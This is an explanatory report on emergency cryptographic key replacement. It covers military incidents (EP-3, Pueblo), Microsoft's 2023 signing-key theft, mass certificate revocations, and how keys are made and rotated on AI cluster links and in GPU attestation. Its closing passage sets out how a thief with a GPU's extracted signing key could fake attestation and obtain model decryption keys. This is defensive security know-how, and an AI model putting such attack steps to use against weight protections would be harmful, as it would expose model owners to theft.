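Before landing, the crew threw out a box containing key canisters, codebooks and three of their four fill devices. The team estimated that about 95% of the keys and codebooks went overboard. The crew also erased the keys in all 16 encryption devices left on the aircraft, and the team considered those keys unrecoverable. Sixteen keys and codebooks remained on board, and the crew tore the paper by hand and scattered the pieces around the cabin. American experts later showed that they could reassemble key tape torn in this way, and investigators who examined the returned aircraft found that China had kept some of the pieces.

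Much of this material didn't need to be on the flight. The aircraft carried nearly a month of keys and codebook pages that weren't due for use until well after its scheduled landing. The crew could have loaded the keys they needed into an electronic device that erases them easily, and left the tape at their base. The Navy had such devices for its EP-3s, but none was on board.

NSA had every communications key at risk, except one for the Global Positioning System (GPS), replaced within 15 hours of the landing. China could therefore have read only limited Pacific traffic from 31 March and 1 April, and only if it had recorded the signals and pieced the right tape together. When NSA asked, the controlling authorities reported that their nets had sent little traffic on those two days because it was a weekend. Any messages China might have read were low-level tactical reports that soon lost their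 value.

Replacing the GPS key took until 12 April. About 250,000 users, including some in foreign forces, relied on it to check that GPS data was genuine, and nobody had replaced a GPS key worldwide before. For 11 days China might have used the captured key to mislead receivers about their position, though the team found no sign that it had. In effect, the United States kept using a compromised key while it distributed a new one, probably because suspending the old key would have hurt its own forces more.

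The EP-3 Cryptologic Assessment Team rated the damage from the lost cryptographic material as low. It thought the crew had enough time to throw out everything sensitive, and it mainly blamed minimal training in emergency destruction for China obtaining classified material. According to CBS News, a Navy investigation found no fault with the crew's performance but recommended regular destruction drills. The findings are compatible because a crew can perform well in a damaged aircraft and still do badly at a task they have hardly practised.

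### What slows a replacement down

The two cases suggest that the number of copies matters a great deal. The Pueblo totals below are sums of the copies per edition that NSA lists for each captured system.

| Captured material | Copies or users | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pueblo, keys for six cipher-machine systems | About 3,200 copies | Holders told to stop within a day |
| Pueblo, five tactical codes and authentication systems | About 26,000 copies | Replaced within 38 days |
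| EP-3, Pacific communications keys | Not published | Replaced within 15 hours |
| EP-3, worldwide GPS key | About 250,000 users | Replaced within 11 days |

The comparison is rough. The number of copies of a key doesn't show how many stations used it, since one captured broadcast key had 150 copies for an average of 14 subscribers. Telling holders to stop using a key is also much quicker than getting them a replacement, and NSA gives no date for when the new machine keys reached everyone in 1968. Replacing the tactical codes was also less urgent, because they protected short-lived messages and NSA reasoned that if the enemy in Vietnam were reading them, his foreknowledge of American missions would have revealed it.

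Distance also slows key replacement, though less now that keys can be delivered electronically. A paper code has to be carried to every ship and outpost, but a station with working equipment and a safe key-encryption key can get a new traffic key in minutes, wherever it is. Delays today are more likely at stations that are out of contact or whose key-encryption key has also been stolen.

Reserve stocks help only if the enemy hasn't captured the same edition. When North Korea took Pueblo's future keys, it made every other station's copies of them unsafe to use. The captured keys included some for the Navy's worldwide emergency backup system, which ships would have used if their usual keys failed. Each edition of those backup keys had 1,800 copies.

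A station needs reserve key on hand to switch quickly, but if an enemy captures the station, any key it carries is compromised for everyone who uses it. A sensible balance is to give ships and aircraft on dangerous missions only the key they need for the trip, and to hold an emergency edition at safer stations. The ships and aircraft can then receive the new key over the air. For GPS, U.S. Space Command had learned from operations in Europe during the previous two years that follow-on editions should be in place before anyone needs them. The assessment team credited those lessons with helping the worldwide change.

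A controlling authority also has to know which keys are missing. The Pueblo's records were wrong, and the EP-3 team had trouble getting an accurate inventory of the aircraft quickly. The team recommended keeping a ready inventory, destruction records and supersession messages at the base an aircraft flies from. Without an accurate inventory, the safe course is to replace every key that might have been on board, which takes longer and disrupts nets whose keys may not be missing.

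Operators on a net that changes its key every midnight regularly practice part of an emergency replacement. They know how to load a key, and they soon notice if their station has failed to switch. The routine doesn't test whether the warning reaches everyone through a second channel, or how long it takes to deliver a key that nobody has in stock. Army units can train with test keys, which are not allowed to protect real messages, so a controlling authority could rehearse the whole sequence without using up any operational key and time how long the last station takes to change.

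## Emergency key replacement in commercial systems

In the best-documented recent cases, emergency key replacement took days, and in one the plan covered months, even though cloud companies keep their keys on servers and can replace them by software, without couriers or key tape. AI developers rent computing from the same clouds and use many of the same tools, so they may well face the same delays.

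### Microsoft's seven-year-old key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government read the e-mail of 22 organizations and about 500 individuals who used Microsoft's cloud. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, got into the mailboxes of the U.S. Commerce Secretary and the U.S. ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The fullest account is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a U.S. government panel that included experts from industry.

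Storm-0558 got into Microsoft mailboxes without passwords by forging login tokens. When a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a short piece of data that names the user, and signs it with a private key. The mail servers check the signature and, if it is valid, let the token's holder in. Storm-0558 had a copy of one signing key, so it could make a valid token for any user. Microsoft had issued the key for consumer accounts only, but because of a software flaw, the mail servers also accepted tokens signed with it for business and government accounts.

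Microsoft created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. It changed its consumer signing keys infrequently and by hand, and stopped changing them in 2021 after a major cloud outage linked to this manual process. It had automated the changes for business accounts and meant to do the same for consumer accounts, but hadn't done so by 2023. It also had no automatic alert about the age of active keys. The 2016 key therefore still worked in June 2023, 27 months after its planned retirement.

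Stopping key rotation may have looked cautious because customers notice an outage within minutes, whereas an old key causes no trouble until somebody steals it. The risk of outages can justify a longer cryptoperiod, but not an unlimited one.

### The customer who noticed

The State Department detected the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written their own alert for unusual access to mailboxes, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". It relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. The alert had given false alarms before, but the staff investigated anyway and called Microsoft on 16 June.

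For ten days Microsoft assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or tokens in the usual ways. On 26 June it realized that they were signing their own tokens, and it gave the incident its highest urgency rating the next day. The Board also writes that Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, two days before this discovery, and doesn't explain the discrepancy. On either timeline, disabling the key took little of the total time. The earliest known break-in was on 15 May, so the group had access for at least 32 days before anyone complained to Microsoft, which then took eight to eleven days to find and disable the key.

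Disabling a stolen signing key is more effective than replacing a stolen traffic key, because a signing key cannot decrypt traffic that the thief has already recorded. Storm-0558 returned to phishing almost immediately after Microsoft disabled the stolen key, which suggests that the group had lost its access. Microsoft could also look for victims by searching for tokens signed with the key. Its own systems no longer signed anything with it, so any such token had to be a forgery. Neither measure recovered the messages that the group had already copied.

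### How the key got out

Microsoft investigated 46 theories of the theft, including a dishonest employee and a quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the group had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a snapshot of a computer's memory that Windows saves when it crashes. Microsoft soon realized it had never found a crash dump containing the key, but it didn't correct the announcement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key.

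This uncertainty makes it hard to judge how much replacing the key helps. If Storm-0558 stole the key in 2021, when it is known to have been inside Microsoft's corporate network, regular rotation would have made the copy useless long before 2023. If it had lasting access to the system that held the keys, it could have copied each new one. Microsoft's standard 30-day logs did not go back far enough to establish when the intrusion began. The Board recommends that cloud providers log all access to such keys and keep the logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years afterwards.

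Between 24 June and 3 July Microsoft disabled the key, fixed the flaw that had let it open business accounts, and improved its monitoring. It also replaced other signing keys with ones from its business infrastructure, which it considered safer. In November 2023 it announced a wider security programme, the Secure Future Initiative. Panel member Joyce (2024) credits Microsoft with significant effort to improve its basic security in a personal account, *Cyber Safety Review Board*. The panel as a whole was less satisfied, partly because Microsoft disclosed in January 2024 that a different group, which the U.S. government attributes to Russian intelligence, had broken into its corporate e-mail.

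### What other clouds did differently

The Board found that the other large providers already had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google had automated key changes where it could. It also records many of the tokens it issues in a database, so a forged token fails even if its signature is valid. Amazon Web Services gives each user or role its own keys, and derives signing keys from them that each authorize only a particular action. Oracle requires each customer to have a separate key pair.

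Giving each customer a separate key limits the damage from a stolen key, much as a small cryptonet does. Someone who steals one customer's key from Oracle can impersonate that customer, while Storm-0558's key worked for essentially any mailbox in Microsoft's e-mail service. But the provider has to track far more keys, which is practical only if software does it.

The Board recommends changing keys automatically and frequently, such as monthly, and monitoring the system that changes them. Monitoring is easy to neglect, but without it a failure in that system can leave an old key in place, as Microsoft's decision did.

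### The rules for web certificates

Most companies publish little about how they replace keys. Public websites are an exception, because the authorities that issue their certificates must report failures publicly. The CA/Browser Forum, whose members are mainly certificate authorities and browser makers, sets the rules in its *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026).

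The clause *Reasons for Revoking a Subscriber Certificate* gives a certificate authority 24 hours to revoke a certificate if the owner asks or if there is evidence that someone has compromised its private key. The CA/Browser Forum (2018) defined a key as compromised if an unauthorized person had learned it or merely had access to it, which is close to the U.S. Navy's approach. Authorities have five days for some other faults, including a certificate that doesn't match the authority's own published policy. DigiCert (2025), one of the largest authorities, says these limits also apply to mass revocations and concludes that nobody should use public certificates on systems that can't tolerate prompt revocation.

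The Forum itself cannot penalize authorities. An authority that misses a deadline must file an incident report on Mozilla's public bug tracker, where anyone can question it. Browser makers can then stop trusting the authority, which makes its certificates useless on the web. COMSEC incident reports, by contrast, are usually classified, so outsiders can rarely tell whether units meet their deadlines.

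The Forum is also shortening the maximum life of a certificate, which has been 200 days since March 2026. The CA/Browser Forum (2025) recorded the vote, and Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* sets out the steps. The last two columns of the table show the average time left on a certificate when a thief copies its key at a random moment, and the minimum number of renewals a company with 1,000 certificates needs each year.

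| Certificate issued | Maximum life | Average time left after a theft | Renewals a year per 1,000 certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days | About 920 |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days | About 1,800 |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days | About 3,700 |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 24 days | About 7,800 |

The shorter limits reduce the harm from undetected thefts. They also make manual renewal so tedious that most large companies will probably have to automate it. An authority must check that the customer controls the website's domain name, but it can reuse an old check for a limited period. *Voting Period Begins* (Clint Wilson, 2025), the notice that opened the vote, proposed cutting that period from 398 days to 10, which will push companies to automate the checks as well.

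Shorter certificates don't help if a company's software renews them for the same old key, because a thief's copy then goes on working.

The same mistake was possible after Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that became public in April 2014. It let outsiders read pieces of a server's memory, sometimes including its private key. Installing the corrected software stopped further leaks but did not secure keys that had already leaked. To protect the site against someone with a stolen key, its owner also had to generate a new key, get a certificate for it and have the old certificate revoked.

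### DigiCert's five days

In July 2024 DigiCert discovered a fault in one of its checks of domain name control. The check asked customers to publish a random value in their domain's records, and DigiCert had been leaving out the required leading underscore. Nobody was known to have stolen a key, but the rules still required revocation within 24 hours. SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revoking 83,000 Certificates of 6,800 Customers* put the total at 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers.

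According to DigiCert's public incident report (Rowley, 2024), the company filed its first notice of the fault at 02:17 UTC on 29 July, but didn't send customers the revocation notice until 22:36, when it had a list of the affected certificates. It counted the 24-hour revocation period from the later time. Staff later explained that only one team could search the certificate database properly, and that this team wasn't readily available when the fault was discovered.

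Many customers never saw the warning, and some took it for phishing. DigiCert (2024) reported that some operators of critical infrastructure couldn't replace all their certificates in time without interrupting critical services. CISA, the U.S. cybersecurity agency, warned of temporary disruption in its own alert, *DigiCert Certificate Revocations* (2024), and urged customers to replace the certificates.

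One customer, Alegeus Technologies, obtained a temporary restraining order from a federal judge in Utah about an hour after applying, before DigiCert could respond. The order protected only Alegeus's websites, for up to seven days. DigiCert had also heard from other customers and from browser makers about the likely harm, and within an hour of the order it decided to give everyone up to 120 hours. It then worked with Alegeus to renew the company's certificates, and the court lifted the order on 3 August at the request of both sides.

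Google's Chrome team told DigiCert that it could not grant exceptions and that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks. It also said that it wouldn't penalize a certificate authority for this delay alone. Nobody had the power that a military controlling authority has to weigh the risk for the whole net and choose another option.

DigiCert first tried to limit the delay to customers with exceptional circumstances. Once it had made one exception, so many others applied that its staff couldn't review the requests in time. On 1 August it delayed every revocation until 3 August, except where the customer had already finished replacing certificates. It revoked the last of the 83,267 at about 19:30 UTC on the 3rd, 117 hours after it started counting the time allowed for revocation and 137 hours after its first notice. It also found 1,308 affected e-mail certificates that hadn't been on the original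 list, and took until 9 August to revoke those.

The delay was probably reasonable in this case, since the fault was a kind of paperwork error and a sudden revocation could have cut off critical services. But if thieves had held the private keys, they could have impersonated the sites for four more days. An authority that can't revoke certificates quickly for a minor fault is unlikely to do so for a major one, because its customers have to replace the same certificates either way.

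According to Rowley, the delay happened mainly because most customers still didn't use automation. Even some who did couldn't replace their certificates within a day. Renewal software normally waits until a certificate is close to expiry, so it needs a signal to renew early. A protocol extension called ACME Renewal Information (ARI) provides that signal, but DigiCert's systems didn't support it yet. Adding ARI support was the only remedy the company committed to in the report.

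### Seventy-five million certificates

Automation didn't solve the problem for Microsoft in 2025. Its certificate authority, Microsoft PKI Services, had made a typing error in a policy document, which wrongly stated that its certificates lacked a particular setting. The certificates worked as intended but didn't match the published policy, so the rules gave Microsoft five days to revoke the about 75.4 million that were still valid.

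Microsoft could renew certificates centrally, and many of its customers began using the new ones within 24 to 48 hours. Revoking the old ones was harder because adding tens of millions at once would have produced revocation lists of more than 600 megabytes, which other computers have to download. Some computers would have timed out or been unable to read the lists, and might then have rejected valid certificates as well.

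Microsoft therefore planned to revoke the certificates in batches from 28 May to 15 November 2025, a period of 171 days, and expected many to expire before their batch was due. It had known about the risk from earlier planning and had already started splitting the lists into smaller parts. Microsoft PKI Services (2025) reported that staff gave the wrong reason code for a batch of 25,000 revocations in the first days of the work.

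More than 90% of the valid certificates were no longer in use. Microsoft suspected that faulty customer software had been requesting new certificates needlessly, but hadn't confirmed this. The tens of millions of unused certificates its automated system had issued made the emergency much larger than necessary, so operators that automate issuing keys also need to automate deleting them.

### Inventory, automation and deadlines

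The three cases differ too much for a strict comparison. In the Microsoft case, an attacker stole a single key, while the two certificate cases began with clerical or technical faults and involved no known theft.

| Case | What the operator had to withdraw | Time allowed | Time taken or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | 1 signing key | No published limit | 8 to 11 days from the State Department's call |
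| DigiCert, 2024 | 83,267 certificates | 24 hours | About 117 hours |
| Microsoft, 2025 | 75.4 million certificates | 5 days | 171 days planned, after a month's preparation |

A poor inventory explains only some of the lost time. DigiCert needed most of a day to tell customers which certificates to replace. In 2023 Microsoft had no alert that the 2016 key was still valid. After the State Department's call, however, it lost time mainly by assuming an ordinary theft of passwords or tokens. In 2025 Microsoft had an inventory of its customers' certificates, but the size of the revocation lists delayed it. A useful inventory would list every key with its age, its owner and the systems that accept it, and the staff on duty could search it at any hour.

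Automation matters most for customers with many certificates. DigiCert's affected customers averaged about 12 each. If replacing one by hand takes half an hour, four people can replace 12 in an hour and a half, but they would need more than five days of round-the-clock work to replace 1,000. Software could replace all 1,000 in minutes if the certificate authority can issue them that fast and the customer's servers can load them without a restart.

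Strict deadlines still seem to help. DigiCert missed its deadline by almost four days, but it revoked more than 80,000 certificates within a week. Without the rule, it might have left them in use until they expired. However, a deadline that customers can't meet leads to requests for exceptions, which the authority then has to judge when it is busiest. It would be better to decide beforehand which systems can have a delay, for how long and on whose approval.

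Certificate authorities now have to prepare for mass revocation. In the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025), 29 of the 30 participating issuers voted to require plans for it, and one abstained. Since December 2025, the resulting clause, *Mass Revocation Plans*, has required authorities to declare that they maintain a plan, test it every year and learn from the results.

Having a mass-revocation plan doesn't guarantee fast revocation. In October 2025 SHECA, a Chinese certificate authority that had voted for the requirement, reported a delayed revocation involving 6,920 certificates, of which only 1,391 were still valid. SHECA said it had strictly followed its plan.

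The annual test can also be fairly easy. *Mass Revocation Incident Preparation and Testing Plan*, a template for meeting Mozilla's requirements, accepts simulations and tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through a hypothetical emergency. Mozilla had considered a stricter proposal, discussed in Ben Wilson (2024), *MRSP 3.0*, that each authority revoke 30 randomly chosen certificates within five days every year. One participant called this harsh on the customers but feasible.

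A live test of that kind would reveal more than a tabletop exercise, because it would show whether customers read the notices and how long the slowest takes to install a new certificate. Replacing thirty certificates wouldn't show whether the revocation lists can cope with millions. A company that has a private certificate authority could replace a larger random sample without disturbing outside customers, on a working day when staff are available to fix whatever breaks.

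## How keys are made and replaced on AI cluster links

AI clusters mostly use separate keys for identifying machines and for encrypting their traffic. Each type of link has its own way of making these keys, so the type of link determines whether an operator can replace a key in seconds or has to stop a training run.

### The links in a cluster

Most AI computation runs on graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar accelerators. In each server, an ordinary processor (CPU) sends data and instructions to the accelerators over PCI Express (PCIe), a standard connection inside computers. The accelerators exchange results over a faster link, which NVIDIA, the largest maker, calls NVLink. A network connects the servers, and optical fibre connects the buildings.

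| Link | Encryption on offer in 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| CPU to accelerator | NVIDIA's confidential-computing modes, or PCIe's own link encryption | PCIe encryption needs support in the CPU, the GPU and any switch between them |
| Accelerator to accelerator in one server | NVLink encryption on NVIDIA's Blackwell generation | Up to eight GPUs, and none on the older Hopper generation |
| Accelerator to accelerator across a rack | NVLink encryption on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 | Little public detail about the keys |
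| Server to server | MACsec, IPsec, PSP or Ultra Ethernet's security layer | Support varies between network cards and switches |
| Building to building | MACsec or IPsec | Speed of the encrypting equipment |

Encryption is best established on the longest links, which run between data centres. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all said they encrypt this traffic. There is much less evidence about links inside the buildings. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's support forum, one customer reports having eight-GPU Blackwell servers working with full NVLink encryption.

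Some operators may leave encryption off because it slows the work. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but the accompanying tests show throughput losses between 1.0% and 7.5%. A 5% loss on a billion-dollar cluster wastes $50 million worth of equipment. The tests covered only inference (running a finished model), not training.

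Large training jobs that span many servers usually rely on GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without going through the CPU. NVIDIA's operations guide (2025) lists this feature as unsupported in its confidential modes, so those modes suit a model that fits in one server better than a training run on thousands of GPUs.

Other chipmakers seem to be further behind. elsiejang1 surveyed public documents for a personal blog post in early 2026, *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, and found on-chip confidential computing only in NVIDIA's products. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips lacked it, and AMD's Instinct GPUs depended on protection in the CPU. A developer that runs the same model on several makers' chips has to protect it even on those with the weakest built-in protection.

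### MACsec

MACsec usually encrypts Ethernet traffic one hop at a time, for example between a server and a switch. The switch decrypts each frame and encrypts it again for the next hop, so it holds keys too.

Both ends of a hop start with a shared long-lived secret called the connectivity association key. An operator can enter it by hand, or the ends can derive it from a login with certificates. They then run the MACsec Key Agreement protocol:

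1. Each end computes two more keys from the shared secret. One authenticates the protocol's messages, and the other encrypts keys for delivery.
2. The ends elect one of themselves as key server.
3. The key server generates a traffic key, encrypts it under the delivery key and sends it.
4. Once both ends have installed the new key, they start sending under it, but for a short time they still accept frames sent under the old one.

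Traffic keeps flowing during a key change because every frame carries a number that identifies its key. The standard calls for a new traffic key when about three-quarters of the packet numbers have been used, and many products can also change the key on a timer.

Using a shared secret to replace keys on an AI cluster link is much like the military's over-the-air rekeying, and it fails in the same way if a thief has the secret. The operator then has to install a new secret at both ends by another route.

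Many switches accept a list of shared secrets with start dates, which works like a stock of reserve keys. But a thief who copied the switch's configuration may have the whole list. If the shared secret instead came from a certificate login with a fresh Diffie–Hellman exchange, the two ends of the link can log in again and get a new secret that the thief can't compute.

### IPsec

IPsec keeps packets encrypted from one endpoint to the other, however many routers lie between them. It suits links between buildings where another company owns some of the equipment along the route. Its keys normally come from version 2 of the Internet Key Exchange protocol (IKEv2).

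The two ends begin with a Diffie–Hellman exchange and send each other random numbers. They use both to compute a parent secret, which protects the rest of the negotiation. Each end then proves its identity with a signature or a pre-shared secret, and they compute the first traffic keys from the parent secret.

To change the traffic keys, the two ends exchange new random numbers, set up a second encrypted tunnel, move their traffic into it and delete the first. They may add a fresh Diffie–Hellman exchange, but the protocol doesn't require one. Without it, the new keys don't protect against an attacker who has copied the parent secret. TLS's built-in key update has the same weakness.

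Each end of a link applies its own key lifetime. The two lifetimes can differ, and the shorter one takes effect. An administrator can usually force a key change immediately, and traffic continues if the software sets up the new tunnel before it closes the old one.

### PSP and Ultra Ethernet

A busy server may have a million connections open at once, and storing a separate key for each takes up scarce memory on its network card. Google designed the PSP Security Protocol (PSP) to avoid this. The card computes the keys for incoming traffic as it needs them, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol*.

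The card first generates a random device key, which software must not be able to read. When a program opens a connection, the card derives a receiving key from the device key and an index number. The program passes the receiving key to the sender over a secure channel, such as TLS. The sender encrypts each packet with this key and puts the index in the packet's header. When a packet arrives, the card uses the index to derive the key again and decrypts the packet.

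Management software replaces the device key periodically, usually once a day. The card keeps the previous device key so that existing connections keep working, and one bit in each packet shows which of the two keys applies. If the key changes every midnight, a connection opened just after midnight can keep its key for almost 48 hours, while one opened just before midnight can keep it for little more than 24. Programs are supposed to reconnect before the next change.

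An operator can also rotate the device key twice in quick succession, which discards both old keys. All incoming connections that used them stop working until the programs reconnect. A single rotation would leave a stolen connection key usable. Each card's device key covers only incoming traffic, so securing both directions requires rotating the keys at both ends.

The device key has to stay inside the hardware because anyone who managed to extract it could read everything sent to that card under it, whereas a stolen connection key exposes only one direction of one connection.

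Linux currently supports PSP only for TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, and only with suitable network cards. Many AI clusters use RDMA for training traffic, so Linux's PSP support wouldn't protect that traffic. Linux also has no standard method for exchanging the connection keys, so each application has to arrange its own.

Ultra Ethernet is an industry effort to adapt Ethernet for AI and scientific computing. Its first specification, published in June 2025, includes an optional security layer for traffic that would otherwise use RDMA. Machines in a group called a secure domain share one key, and each machine derives its traffic keys from it.

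The secure domain is effectively a cryptonet, and choosing its size involves the same trade-off. If an operator put a whole cluster in a single domain, they would have to replace the key on thousands of machines after one theft.

### From the CPU to the GPU

PCIe's own encryption, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), runs in the hardware at each end of the connection. The host first uses the industry-standard Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) to authenticate the device by its certificate and set up a secure session through a key exchange. Trusted software or firmware on the host then sends the device its IDE traffic keys through this session and loads the same keys into the host's end. Each end can hold two sets of keys, so it can load a new set and switch over without stopping traffic.

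The white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes IDE as an alternative for Blackwell GPUs with compatible CPUs, but elsewhere calls it a future option. A buyer would therefore need to check whether a particular system has it.

NVIDIA's more common method, which doesn't use IDE, runs the GPU driver inside a confidential virtual machine. The CPU isolates this virtual machine from the server's owner and from other software on the server. The driver sets up an SPDM session with the GPU's firmware, and a Diffie–Hellman exchange gives both the secret they need for their traffic keys.

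To send data to the GPU, the virtual machine encrypts it with AES-GCM and puts the result in an area of ordinary memory called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies it from there, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it. Someone who controls the host can read the bounce buffer but sees only ciphertext.

These keys disappear when the operator shuts down the virtual machine or resets the GPU. NVIDIA's operations guide warns that they can also be lost by accident, because the driver destroys them if it unloads when nothing is using the GPU. The GPU then won't start another session until a reset has erased its contents, so NVIDIA advises customers to keep the driver loaded.

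A reset is a thorough way of replacing the keys, but it stops the job, and the operator then has to reload the model. Loading a terabyte of weights at 10 gigabytes a second takes about 100 seconds, plus the time to restart the virtual machine and check the hardware. A training job also loses whatever it has computed since it last saved its progress.

### Encrypted NVLink, from eight GPUs to a rack

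On Hopper servers, eight GPUs can work together in Protected PCIe mode, which encrypts the link to the CPU but leaves NVLink unencrypted. A reply in another NVIDIA forum thread, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, calls this an explicit trade-off between performance and security. It argues that an attacker would probably struggle to find equipment that can record NVLink and would have to modify the circuit board to attach it. The customer might also notice errors or a drop in speed. These obstacles would be less of a problem for a foreign intelligence service with months of access to the building than for a casual thief.

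Blackwell GPUs have hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic at close to full speed. NVIDIA documents this for groups of up to eight GPUs.

The Vera Rubin NVL72 is supposed to extend encryption to a whole rack. VentureBeat reported in January 2026 that the system encrypts every bus across 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, as well as the NVLink fabric, and called it the first platform to do so at rack scale. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also describes protection at rack scale, with performance close to that of an unencrypted system. Neither source explains how the GPUs make or replace their NVLink keys.

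Hardware support doesn't always mean the software is ready. NVIDIA's confidential-container system runs AI software in packaged units inside confidential virtual machines. Its *Release Notes* list several Hopper and Blackwell products for the first general release, but no 72-GPU rack.

### NVIDIA's rotation threshold

When NVIDIA first released its confidential mode for general use, it listed the lack of key rotation as a known issue. Customers who wanted new keys had to shut down their virtual machines and start them again.

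NVIDIA has since added automatic key rotation, but not for every GPU configuration. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur wrote that the software automatically supported replacing keys. NVIDIA's release notes from that month (2025) ruled out rotation for single Blackwell GPUs and for the eight-GPU Hopper mode. The only other configuration listed was single Hopper GPUs. Later drivers added NVLink encryption for eight Blackwell GPUs and may have added rotation too.

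Without key rotation, a job can run out of nonces, the numbers that must never be reused with the same key. NVIDIA warns that this will crash the application in Protected PCIe mode. The white paper gives the limit as nearly 2^96 nonces, which would last about 2.5 trillion years at a billion a second. The crash is a practical concern only if the part of the nonce that counts messages is much shorter than 96 bits, but the release notes don't give its length.

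Where key rotation works, customers can set the threshold that triggers it. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing definitions* expresses this threshold as "attacker advantage", the measure used to limit how much data one key may protect. An advantage of 2^−50 would require a new key roughly every three minutes on a link carrying 64 gigabytes a second.

Replacing a key once traffic reaches a threshold is sensible, because busy links get new keys more often without the operator having to predict the traffic. But an idle link could keep the same key for weeks. An operator who also wants a time limit, to reduce what someone who steals a key can read, would have to arrange it separately. The threshold isn't an emergency control either, and NVIDIA doesn't explain whether lowering it on a running system changes the key immediately.

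### Which secret lasts, and what replaces it

The table covers normal configurations, and individual products may differ.

| Mechanism | Long-lived secret | Source of the traffic key | What triggers a change | Does traffic stop? | Can an operator force a change at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | Shared secret, or a certificate's private key | Key server generates it and sends it encrypted | Packet numbers running low, or a timer | No | Usually, but a stolen shared secret also needs replacing |
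| IPsec with IKEv2 | Private signing key, or a pre-shared secret | Parent secret and random numbers, with optional fresh Diffie–Hellman | Each end's own time or data limit | Normally no | Yes |
| PSP | Device key in the network card, usually for one or two days | Device key and an index in the packet | Device-key rotation, then a new connection | Not if programs reconnect in time | Yes, by rotating twice, which breaks existing connections |
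| Ultra Ethernet | Domain key that a group of machines shares | Domain key and details of the sender | Operator's key-management system | Not if old and new keys overlap | Depends on that system |
| PCIe IDE | Device's private identity key | Host loads it through an SPDM session | Host's policy | No, because each end can hold two sets | Depends on the host's software |
| NVIDIA, CPU to GPU | GPU's private identity key | Diffie–Hellman exchange in an SPDM session | Attacker-advantage threshold, where supported, or a restart | Yes, if it takes a restart | Yes, by restarting the virtual machine or resetting the GPU |
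| NVIDIA, GPU to GPU | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Probably by a restart |

A stolen traffic key is a fairly small problem on all the documented links if the operator knows about the theft. Long-lived secrets cause more trouble. An operator can replace a MACsec secret by entering a new one on two switches, but nobody can replace a GPU's identity that way.

### How attestation works

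Before a machine receives valuable secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model's weights, the owner may want proof that the machine is genuine and correctly configured. Attestation provides this proof as a signed report from the hardware.

On NVIDIA's GPUs it depends on a private signing key that the company fuses into each chip during manufacture. NVIDIA says that software, firmware and the host system never see this key. The check has four main steps:

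1. The verifier sends the GPU a new random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
2. The GPU produces a report on its identity, firmware and settings, which includes the random number, and signs it. The CPU produces similar evidence about the virtual machine.
3. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the reports with reference values for approved hardware and software.
4. If everything matches, a key broker releases the model's decryption key to the virtual machine.

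Because of the third step, a firmware update can make a healthy server fail attestation. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* tells operators to update the reference values before releasing production keys to the changed machines. In an emergency, staff might patch a thousand servers before anyone has approved the new firmware's measurements, and none of those servers could then get its keys back.

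According to NVIDIA, attestation typically happens once, when the workload starts. A server that passed in January might still be running in March, after someone has found a serious flaw in its firmware. NVIDIA recommends regular checks, which would catch this sooner.

### The impostor who passes the check

A thief who extracts the signing key from one GPU can use it on an ordinary, unprotected computer to sign a false report that the computer is a genuine GPU with approved firmware. If he can also forge or obtain matching evidence for the CPU, the verifier will accept both, and the key broker will send him the model's decryption key. He can then read the model's weights if he can get the encrypted copy.

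Making new session keys doesn't shut out an attacker who has stolen a GPU's long-term key. He takes part in the Diffie–Hellman exchange posing as the GPU, so he gets the new key when the other end does. Forward secrecy protects only the sessions that the real GPU held before the theft.

The theft of a key fused into a GPU's silicon resembles the theft of Microsoft's signing key in 2023, except that Microsoft could stop accepting its key and use another. The GPU can't replace its key, so every verifier has to reject that chip's certificate, and the operator may have to retire the chip. Rejecting the certificate doesn't close sessions that the impostor has already opened, so somebody has to find and end those too.

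Intel and AMD reduce this problem for their CPUs by deriving attestation keys partly from the firmware version. After a security update, the CPU signs with a new key and verifiers can refuse the old one. This works if a software flaw leaked the derived key, but not if the attacker has the chip's underlying secret and can derive the new key too.

Operators can make a stolen key much less useful by keeping a list of the GPUs installed in their cluster. If the key broker accepts only the serial numbers on that list, a thief has to extract a key from one of the cluster's GPUs, and can't just buy any genuine GPU and take his time extracting its key. The broker could also raise an alarm if the same GPU appeared to be in two places.

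Extracting such keys is difficult, but in 2025 several academic teams showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat the protections of current Intel and AMD processors. In some cases the teams recovered attestation keys. Both companies replied that their products were not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

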